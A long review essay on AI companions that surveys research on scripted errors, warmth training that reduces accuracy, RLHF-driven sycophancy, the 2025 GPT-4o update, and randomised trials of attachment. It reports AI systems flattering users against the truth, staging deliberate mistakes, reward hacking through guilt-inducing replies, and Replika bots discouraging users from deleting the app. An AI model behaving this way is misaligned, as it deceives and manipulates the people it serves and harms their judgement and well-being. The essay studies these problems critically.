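### Flaws of character without errors that matter

These findings would be consistent if people like flaws of character but want no errors about medicines, facts or their own lives. They might then accept a companion that is vain, gloomy or a bad loser, provided it gets those things right.

Jones classified blunders as central if they concerned the skill on display and peripheral otherwise, and proposed that peripheral ones were more likely to attract people. Several results fit this proposal. The contestant in the 1966 experiment spilled coffee but got no extra answers wrong. MARC's boasting was also peripheral, because it played rock-paper-scissors no worse than the plain version. Replika's users complained about forgotten conversations, and remembering conversations is central to what a companion is for.

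The ERWIN results are a problem for this account because participants clearly preferred the robot that forgot their names. The forgetful MARC also scored highest for rapport, even though these were errors of memory. The errors were probably funny because so little depended on them. A stranger who gets your name wrong after one short meeting does you no harm, but a companion that did so after two years of evening conversations might make you wonder whether it had ever paid attention. If that is right, the importance of an error depends on how much it harms the person, and a designer can't work this out from the type of error alone.

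The account fails more seriously when the mistake concerns something that matters emotionally to the person. Suppose Ruth tells her companion that her sister has died, and three weeks later it asks whether her sister is coming for Christmas. The companion has forgotten a fact, but we would also call a friend who did this thoughtless. Remembering what has happened to someone is part of caring about her, so the companion's question is both a factual error and a flaw of character.

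A companion with a perfect memory can also be thoughtless. One user interviewed by Guo and colleagues was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another asked for something iced, and the companion reminded him not to have cold drinks. In a role-play, a character abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe a user because it remembered that the user was afraid of thunder. If Ruth's companion brought up her sister's death during a birthday party, the remark could hurt her even if every fact were right.

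Guo and colleagues therefore wrote *Reconsider*, a procedure that a language model follows before it uses a memory. The model checks whether the information is still valid, whether the user permits its use, whether it adds anything, whether there is a reason to use it now, and how much of it to use. It then ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks first. In 400 comparisons across five models, two AI judges favoured replies written with the procedure, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. The results were inconclusive for two of the models, and no users judged the replies. Still, the procedure shows that "never forget" is too simple an objective for a companion's memory.

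A further difficulty arises if one machine is both companion and carer. When Ruth hears it confuse her neighbours' names, she may start to doubt what it tells her about her tablets, as the research on algorithms would predict. Or she may find the confusion charming and take the tablets without checking, as the research on faulty robots suggests. Neither reaction is based on how reliable the medicine reminders are. A designer could reduce the problem by having the machine give reminders in a separate voice that is never playful, though Ruth would still need to learn what the change of voice meant.

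### Can developers train warmth and accuracy separately?

All of this assumes that a developer can give a system more character without changing its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested that assumption for one trait, warmth. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions, for example through friendliness and concern.

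They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each of ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style. They then trained five models from 2024 further on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, one of Mistral and one of Qwen. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

The team compared the original and warm models on four sets of questions with checkable answers, covering trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. After the warmth training, the error rate rose by these amounts.

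| Questions | Increase in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.43 points after the team controlled for differences between models and tasks. That figure is for questions with nothing added, while the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points.

Errors became more frequent in situations where people might turn to a companion. The gap in errors between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and was 11 points when they stated a false belief. In one example, a user says she feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. But the gap shrank to about 5 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

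Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls to find out whether warmth was responsible:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The training had therefore not damaged the models in general.
- Warm replies were shorter on average, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. After adjusting for length, the team still found an increase of 6.99 points.
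- The team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so retraining alone did not explain the damage.
- Instructing three of the original models to be warm, with no retraining, sometimes caused a similar loss of accuracy, but a smaller and less consistent one.

The experiment shows that training a model to be warmer can also make it less accurate. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve every fact when it rewrote the replies, but the models trained on those replies still became less accurate. A developer who adjusts only a companion's tone can therefore make its medical answers worse without noticing, especially if she checks it only with standard tests.

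The experiment doesn't show that a warm model must be inaccurate. The warm models kept most of their general knowledge, so the difference seems to lie in how they used it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn to link warmth with inaccuracy from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind, or from raters who reward warmth over correctness. The researchers propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they leave open whether either would work. Companies may already use more careful methods than those in the experiment, and newer models may respond differently.

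The kind of warmth matters too. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of the work, print the instructions they gave GPT-4o for rewriting replies. The messages had to be "extremely warm", as if from the user's most supportive friend, and had to reassure users and validate their feelings. A model that learns to validate feelings may easily go on to validate beliefs. A gruff friend who drives you to hospital and tells you that you are wrong is also warm, but this training set would contain few replies in that style.

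A companion may not need to be so warm. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that warmth affected how close people felt to a model and how much they trusted it, but nearly all the effect came from raising warmth from low to medium or high. The study also suggests that trust depends less on warmth than on whether the model's claims seem coherent and stable. A moderately warm companion might therefore keep most of the benefit of warmth while losing less accuracy, but that would need a direct test.

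### Does a scripted mistake deceive the user?

A developer who can't risk real errors could script harmless ones. The system would have the right answer but occasionally give a wrong one for effect, as ERWIN did. Whether this satisfies a person depends on why she wants a fallible companion.

If a user wants to be amused, a script can work even when she knows about it. MARC's players at first believed its excuses, and some thought the robot or its operator really had not been ready. They found the excuses entertaining once the robot had repeated them so often that nobody could take them seriously. Someone who picks an absent-minded character from a menu has agreed to a performance, like someone watching a clown drop plates, so she has not been deceived.

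Defenders of scripted mistakes can also point out that people fail on purpose for each other's benefit. A grandfather may lose at cards deliberately so that a child enjoys the game, and few would call him a liar. If a lonely man feels more at ease with a companion that sometimes loses track of the conversation, it may seem fussy to object that the lapses are scripted.

But he may want a companion that is limited in the way he is, so that he doesn't feel inferior and isn't the only one who forgets things. A script can't give him that, because a system that has his name on file and calls him Dave hasn't forgotten anything. He feels less alone in his failings only while he believes the mistake is real, so the script works by deceiving him. As with Hyodol's greeting, the guarantee defeats the purpose, because a scheduled mistake doesn't show that the companion shares his weakness.

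The deception could also cause practical problems. If some errors are staged, a user can't tell which ones are real, so she can no longer use errors to judge when to rely on the system. If she finds out, she may feel let down. "Scripted" was already one of the most common terms in the posts by Replika users that Vidler and Middleweek collected.

ERWIN's script would be especially risky for older users. The robot told people that they had given a different name at the last meeting. A healthy adult can laugh at this, but someone with early dementia who already doubts her own memory might believe the robot. Even if a user has agreed to a forgetful character, the robot should never contradict her about her own life, because she may not recognise the joke at the time.

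Some imperfections don't require pretence. Suppose Ruth plays draughts with her robot. If the robot looks only two moves ahead, it can really overlook a trap, whereas if it sees the trap and moves into it anyway, it is losing on purpose. Ruth can know about the two-move limit and still enjoy winning, just as golfers enjoy winning with a handicap.

Designers can limit memory in the same way. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes Ombre Brain, a component for AI companions that imitates how human memories fade. This can make recall feel natural, but a scoring formula, rather than the user, determines what the companion remembers. If the formula gave her sister's death too little weight, Ruth's companion could forget it along with last week's shopping list. Another companion in the same study, N.E.K.O, records the user's corrections. If Ruth could mark certain memories as permanent, her companion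 could really forget small things and still remember the death.

Language models also make unscripted mistakes, which a companion can at least correct. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reports an experiment in which a social chatbot told 120 people something false, and they then received a correction from the same chatbot, an expert chatbot or a webpage. When the social chatbot corrected itself, people who felt more connected to it changed their beliefs more. Connection made no such difference when the correction came from the expert chatbot or the webpage. The study recommends that social chatbots correct their own mistakes.

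This kind of fallibility is honest, but a developer can't confine it to harmless subjects. Ruth might act on a wrong answer about her tablets before the companion corrects it. The connection that helps a correction succeed may also make the original error more convincing.

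## Do people want a companion that agrees with them or one with a will of its own?

Suppose Ruth's daughter forgets Ruth's birthday, and when a present arrives a week late, Ruth sends it back unopened. She asks her companion whether she was right. She would like it to say yes, but she would also like an honest opinion. If the companion always agrees with her, she can't learn anything about the quarrel from its answer.

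Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of truth or their interests. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish agreeing with a false statement from what they call social sycophancy, which is affirming the person herself, including her actions and self-image. A chatbot can flatter a user while contradicting her. For example, if she says she thinks she did something wrong, it might reply that she did what was right for her.

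### How training on approval produces flattery

Reward models learn from people's choices between replies, and people tend to choose replies that agree with them. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters prefer sycophantic replies to correct ones a significant part of the time.

Even a slight lean can have a large effect. Suppose two replies are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters pick that one 60% of the time. Under the formula that Meta's team used for its AI characters, the reward model will learn to score the agreeable reply about 0.4 points higher. In a common version of the training that follows,

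new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(lead / β),

where β is a number the developer chooses, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. If the model used to agree half the time and β is 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise from 1 to 1 to about 58 to 1. The model now agrees 98% of the time, although the raters preferred agreement in only 60% of cases.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that when models are trained in practice with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it is often unclear whether sycophancy increases because of the learned score, the algorithm that maximises it or the two together. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because a choice between two replies doesn't record why the rater preferred one. That may be true, but developers can also train on other signals.

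### The GPT-4o update

A failed update to ChatGPT shows how much those other signals matter. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the chatbot's model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

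OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The users who tried the model before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy yet and went by the users' response. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to the company giving too much weight to short-term feedback. It adds that no single default personality can suit the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

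This is good evidence that approval of single replies can be a poor guide to what people want over time. Someone might give a thumbs-up to one compliment but be tired of them by the hundredth. It is weaker evidence that most users disliked the flattery, because neither statement gives the number of users who complained, and OpenAI itself judged that the model had fallen short.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many users asked for the old model that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. People who talked to GPT-4o every night may have missed its humour or its way of putting things. They may also have missed being flattered, although OpenAI had withdrawn the especially flattering April version more than three months earlier. Those who protested were probably the most attached users, but their protest suggests that some people want a particular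 character to stay, even when its maker considers the replacement better.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time. The models' average was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

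The human answers to the general questions came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Simanaitis (2026) quotes a letter to the journal *Science* by Shaoshuai Meng, who objects that people flatter each other too and that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people behave in real social life. Cheng's team replied that they had chosen people with no personal stake in the conflict, and left open whether those close to the person seeking advice would agree with her more or less. If a companion is meant to be like a friend, a stranger on Reddit may be the wrong standard, since a friend might comfort Ruth tonight and bring up the returned present on Sunday.

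The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where, unknown to them, Reddit readers had judged their side to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that the team had set up to endorse or criticise what they had done. The table shows the effect of a flattering reply compared with a critical one, on a scale from 1 to 7.

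| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one. Flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

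Warm wording did not change the effect on people's judgement, so a designer can't remove that effect just by making a companion sound colder. However, the warmth experiment found that training a model to be warm can make it agree more.

The experiments had no neutral reply, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite, rather than from flattery making them less so. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people who became more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The team also took its measurements straight after a single conversation and did not follow up to see whether anyone reconciled.

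### Why people rate the flatterer higher

Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to return to it with similar questions. But they often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so many of them seem to have taken its approval as an independent judgment, and their ratings don't necessarily show that they wanted flattery. In the experiment with human and AI labels, flattery also had more effect on those who saw the adviser as objective.

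Stanford (2026) quotes Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, as saying that users are aware that models flatter them. This is compatible with what the participants said, since Ruth can know that chatbots flatter people and still believe that she was right this time.

Feeling understood may matter more than advice or praise. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let people choose between AI response styles. A majority preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. But a companion could understand Ruth without taking her side. It could tell her that the forgotten birthday must have hurt and that sending back the present was unkind. A test that compares only endorsement with criticism can't show how many people would prefer that kind of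 response.

People also differ in how much agreement they want. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) reports what LGBTQ+ people think of asking chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Some disliked the constant agreement, and one called chatbots "too pro-me". Others valued being able to vent and have their feelings validated, often because they had no comparable support from people. If someone's family treats her identity as a mistake, a chatbot that takes her side may be correcting an unfair judgement. The difficulty for designers is that the same chatbot would also take her side when she was wrong.

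### Companions that argue back

Users of companion apps also complain about the opposite of flattery. In *How Do Users Negotiate Harmful Value Conflicts with AI Companions?*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) analysed 146 public posts by people whose companions had, for example, made discriminatory remarks, tried to control them or dismissed something sensitive they had disclosed. The team excluded quarrels that users had wanted as part of a role-play. Those quarrels suggest that at least some people enjoy a companion that resists them.

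The researchers then built Minion, a browser extension that suggests replies for conflicts with a companion. The suggestions range from gentle persuasion to setting a boundary or appealing to agreed rules. Over one week, 22 experienced users tried it in scenario-based conflicts. They combined soft and hard approaches, and tended to treat the companion as they would a person, explaining themselves and trying to work things out before the conflict escalated. The users found conflicts about universalism (concern for the welfare of all people) and tradition (respect for the customs of one's culture or religion) especially hard to resolve, particularly when the companion's assigned personality or the platform's rules reinforced its position.

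Xiao and colleagues conclude that the companion can't fully take part in a quarrel. It doesn't hold grudges, so harsh words have few consequences for the user. It forgets or overrides the boundaries she sets, so she has to set them again, which is tiring. It apologises when she asks, but the apology doesn't make anyone accountable for what it said.

The study is small, and Minion's suggestions probably influenced what participants tried. Still, the study shows that a companion can be overbearing without having a will of its own. The companions could contradict a user for an hour and then give her any apology she asked for. Someone who wants an independent companion presumably wants its objections to come from a stable view that it will change when given a reason. Training a model to disagree more often would not by itself produce such a companion.

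### Wanting to be chosen

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre describes a lover who wants his beloved to choose him freely, not to be a slave or an automaton. If he learned that her passion came from a love potion, he would feel devalued. But he also can't bear to leave the choice open, since she may choose someone else tomorrow. A vow would not satisfy him either, because then she might be staying only to keep her word. He wants her to be free and yet unable to use her freedom to leave, and Sartre thinks that nobody can have both.

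A developer can provide the guarantee, but the affection then has the same defect as Hyodol's greeting. Suppose a companion is trained with an objective that gives the highest score to replies expressing affection for the user. It then tells Ruth every evening how much it enjoys her company, and would do so even if she were cruel or dull. A remark is evidence that someone likes you only if they would be less likely to make it if they didn't. The companion would make this remark either way, so it isn't evidence that the companion likes Ruth.

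The developer might try to make the affection less certain. If the companion turned cold at random on one day in twenty, Ruth would learn no more from its warmth on the other nineteen than before, because the companion still wouldn't be choosing to be warm. It would be better to make its reactions depend on what she does. If it laughs only at jokes that meet some standard of wit, she has earned the laughter. But the developer has to set that standard and can no longer guarantee a warm response, so a lonely person who is bad at jokes may fail to amuse even her companion.

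A child can usually count on her mother's love, and few people think this makes it worthless. Perhaps people want a guarantee that someone will stand by them, but want praise to depend on what they do. A developer can build much of that into a companion, which would be there every evening and would sometimes tell Ruth she was wrong. This would suit her well after the quarrel with her daughter, but it would not make her feel chosen. The companion gives up nothing for her and would do the same for anyone with an account, whereas a mother gives up sleep and money for her particular child.

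Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, would say that no change to the objective could help. In their account, friends care about each other's good for its own sake, and both welcome the friendship. They argue that current AI systems care about nobody and have no good of their own for a user to care about as a friend would. If they are right, today's companions can't choose Ruth, freely or otherwise.

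Defenders of companion AI can reply that many users want only the experience of being chosen. Xiao and colleagues note that users know their companions are not human and often have genuine feelings for them anyway. Lott and Hasselberger discuss the bioethicist Nancy Jecker, who defends what she calls e-friendship, a one-way affection for a robot that does not like us back. For someone who wants this, the guarantee does not spoil the experience, just as an audience can be moved by a declaration of love that the actor repeats every night.

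One of Cheng and colleagues' results suggests that this is not true of everyone. In the experiment with human and AI labels, participants rated identical replies higher when they believed a person had written them. The largest difference, 1.09 points, was in moral trust, meaning belief in the adviser's integrity. These participants cared about who wrote the replies as well as how they sounded. But they were judging advice from a stranger, and might feel differently about affection from a companion they had known for a year. A user could find out which she wants by asking herself whether she would mind seeing the same loving message on her neighbour's phone.

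### A companion built to want the job

If choosing Ruth requires a real will, a future developer might try to build a being that has one and give it a strong desire for her company. Petersen defends this kind of project in *Designing People to Serve*. He thinks an artificial system could one day be a person, with the same moral standing as a human, and could serve us without our wronging it. Its makers would have to give it desires that serving us would satisfy. Evolution made humans enjoy a good meal, and a designer could make an artificial person enjoy folding laundry just as much.

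Petersen argues for this conclusion in small steps. Creating someone with ordinary human desires is no worse than having a child. Creating someone with an unusual love of mathematics, or someone who delights in making others happy, seems no worse. Evolution might produce such people in the distant future, and it would be strange if they were free but exact duplicates made by a machine were not. The artificial person could also reflect on her desires and resist them, as Gandhi could reason himself out of acting on his hunger.

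Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that nobody should build such persons. His main example is Klara, the "Artificial Friend" in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who wants nothing more than to serve a girl called Josie. In Schwitzgebel's view, Klara matters as much as Josie, but her makers have left her unable to value herself that much. He considers self-respect good in itself, partly because it would be odd to owe respect to every person except yourself. A person with self-respect will sometimes put her own interests first, so her makers can't promise that she will always do what her owner wants.

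Petersen compares artificial servants to a man who is content to wash dishes for a living. Schwitzgebel answers that the dishwasher had, or should have had, a childhood in which he could question the values his parents and society preferred, and that he keeps the job because it serves his own interests. Schwitzgebel accepts that his argument will not persuade classical utilitarians, who judge a world by its pleasure and suffering and would probably approve of a world full of delighted servants.

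Both philosophers are discussing AI systems that are persons, so neither argument counts against a companion that is not a person. Schwitzgebel expects that in twenty years we will still not know how to tell which systems are conscious.

Even if Petersen is right that the servant is not wronged, its owner may be disappointed. He borrows an example from another philosopher, Walker, of a robot nanny built to want only to look after your two children, which begs you for the chance. A companion built this way for Ruth would really want to be with her, but it would have wanted just as much to be with anyone else it had been made for. Sartre's lover would compare the manufacturer's design to a love potion.

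Neither philosopher's position allows Ruth a complete guarantee that her companion will stay. If Schwitzgebel is right, the makers of an artificial person must leave it free to put its own life before hers. Petersen would let them give it a powerful desire for her company, but his defence relies on it being able to reconsider that desire, so it might one day reason its way out of wanting to stay. His argument doesn't justify removing that possibility, even if Ruth asked the makers to.

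## What if the wants of the moment conflict with later or considered wants?

Ruth's companion could please her every evening and still leave her, a year later, with a life she would not have chosen. Suppose she starts talking to it at nine, meaning to be in bed by ten. At eleven she wants to carry on. The next morning she is too tired for lunch with a friend and wishes she had stopped. If the companion follows her wish at eleven, it goes against what she wanted at nine and what she will wish the next morning.

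### Wanting, enjoying and approving

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of second-order desires in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He compares two drug addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict also wants to be free of it, and feels overpowered when he gives in. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. A system that measured only how much each man wanted the drug would treat them alike.

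Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, apply this distinction to design. If someone wants a cigarette now but also wants to stop smoking, giving them one serves their first-order agency but fails their second-order agency. The researchers suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that companions may do harm partly because designers serve only first-order agency.

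The philosopher Gary Watson argued in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire, so adding it to a conflict doesn't show which side represents the person. This is a reason not to let the second-order desire always win. For example, someone brought up to think idleness sinful may want to be rid of a harmless fondness for chatting. A companion that enforced this wish might be imposing her upbringing on her rather than helping her.

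Psychologists also distinguish between liking an experience and wanting it. Liking is the pleasure it gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it out or continue. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting something they like less and less. In rare cases, such as gambling or drug addiction, this does serious damage.

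Whether Ruth enjoys her late conversations matters to anyone who might help her stop. If she no longer enjoys them, she loses little by going to bed early. If she loves them but disapproves of them, she would be giving up a real pleasure, and it is less obvious that her disapproval is a better guide than her enjoyment.

### Dilemmas within one person

In their earlier paper on human-AI relationships, Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas that users of companion AI may face, and connect each to a basic psychological need.

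One dilemma is whether to serve a person's present or future self. An AI that always helps at once may make a person feel competent, but competence also includes being able to change her own habits and circumstances. A system could therefore make its help a little harder to get so that she keeps her skills, or argue with her for her long-term good. Kirk and colleagues accept such persuasion on the condition that the user has sought it. For instance, Ruth might ask her companion to say goodnight at ten, which would give it permission to stop talking even if she wanted to continue at eleven.

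Another dilemma is that autonomy requires a person's choices to be her own, but people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. If Ruth's companion remarks often enough that her daughter sounds selfish, Ruth may come to agree, and it will be hard to tell whether she has recognised something true or just adopted the companion's opinion. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to distinguish legitimate changes of preference from undue influence.

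The remaining dilemma is between AI company and human company. An AI companion can relieve loneliness, and some users credit theirs with helping them through suicidal thoughts. But someone who spends her evenings with an agreeable AI gets less practice at compromise. Loneliness also tends to come before strong attachment to an AI, so a person might rely on the AI more as her relationships with people weaken, and let those relationships weaken further.

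An AI can worsen all three dilemmas without anyone intending it. In AI safety, reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. Kirk and colleagues call it "social reward hacking" when an AI uses social cues to shape a person's preferences and perceptions, earning short-term reward in a way that harms their long-term well-being. The reward might be a longer conversation, a personal disclosure or a good rating.

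The Chai app favoured replies that got users to write back. If making users feel guilty about leaving has that effect, an app like this can end up sending more guilt-inducing replies, even if nobody at the company thought of the tactic. Kirk and colleagues report that Replika chatbots have tried to dissuade users from deleting the app. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about how their companion would go on if they could no longer talk to it, and who had stopped talking to it for about a day while thinking this over.

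### What happens when chance decides who gets a companion

People who use companions a lot differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups can't show the companion's effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial that avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to chat with a companion or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Overall, the groups did not differ in social health, loneliness or relationships with family and friends. Over the first two weeks, companion users reported a growing desire to connect with other people, contrary to what many critics would predict.

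*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial and gives the number of participants as 183. It adds that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion at a four-week follow-up. A trial of this size can miss small effects, and ten minutes a day is far less than the blogger's hours without a break. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that companions are inherently addictive.

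In a later trial, Kirk and colleagues tested which features of an AI make people attached to it. They took a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, and found a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity, that corresponds to seeking a relationship. When they added this vector, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and confided in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They could adjust the strength of the behaviour by changing how much of the vector they added.

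The team randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the model, from −1 (most distant) to +1 (most relationship-seeking). Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomised whether they discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. The table shows how ratings of the relationship-seeking versions differed from those of the distant ones, in points on 0–100 scales.

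| Outcome | Average difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, around +0.5, while the most relationship-seeking version put people off. The team estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the level at which people became most attached.

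People rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging, but the lead shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. About half of that change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking versions, and half from people warming to the distant ones. Sadness when conversations ended rose by about two points a week across all versions, slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones, and people felt less understood as the weeks went on.

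Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting that has become separate from liking. That is plausible, but the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, and someone can be sad to say goodbye without craving more. The team also found that wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of participants, which they take as a sign that dependence is forming. But wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated.

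The randomised comparison is better evidence of dependence. One extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one. The team estimated one extra case for every 11 people who had both a relationship-seeking version and personal topics, compared with people who had neither.

The friendlier versions lifted people's mood after a conversation, but by less as the month went on, and the team found no clear effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

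The personal conversations did not necessarily harm them. In a parallel study, 1,506 other people had only one conversation, at the start of the month. Participants in the main trial who discussed personal matters were no worse off than these people, and those who discussed policy were better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that personal conversations kept people from something that would have benefited them more. However, they did not assign people to the two studies at random, so this comparison is weaker than those within the main trial.

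The fading appeal may be the most useful result for a developer. A company that trained a model on ratings from the first session would have relied on an advantage nearly three times as large as the one that remained a month later.

### Voice, text and time spent

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Average loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the month, but because every group used a chatbot, the team could not tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible.

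The differences between the groups were small. People who talked to either voice ended less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. People given personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose freely, which counts somewhat against the view that talking about feelings with a chatbot makes people dependent on it.

Fang and colleagues adjusted these results for how long each person used the chatbot, which also differed between the groups, from 4.4 minutes a day for text to 6.2 for the expressive voice. If a pleasant voice leads people to talk for longer, and talking for longer harms them, the adjustment hides part of the harm. The adjusted results compare people who spent equal time on voice and text, but those people may differ in other ways that randomisation no longer fully balances.

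The study's most worrying result is only a correlation. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but the researchers had not assigned them to use it more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a participant whose partner left in the second week might well have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more.

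Companions may also have effects that take longer than four weeks to appear. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and confide in them more at the follow-up. Those whose use stayed high had lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of that link.

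The link was very small. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense would, on average, have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of seeing people less. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use and time with other people in the same survey, so their figures fit equally well with people turning to chatbots after losing touch with their friends. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey, and they may have fared differently.

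In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Some described comfort, a chance to work out who they were, and practice for difficult conversations. Others described neglected schoolwork and companions that had taken the place of friends. Some felt guilt or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. Because the team searched for posts about attachment and overuse, the posts can't show how common either experience is. They do show that a single verdict on companions would be misleading, since an app that helps one shy teenager practise talking to people may give another a reason to avoid it.

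### Can a companion succeed too well?

Shi (2026), in *Relational Co-Adaptation in Emotionally Supportive AI*, argues that the better a companion meets the emotional needs a person expresses, the more that person may gradually adjust their idea of what company should be like. An older woman who gets used to a companion that is patient at three in the morning and never needs a lift to hospital may start to find her friends demanding and unreliable, and lose practice at getting on with them. The companion would then have weakened her capacity for human ties by giving her what she asked for, which Shi calls the authenticity paradox.

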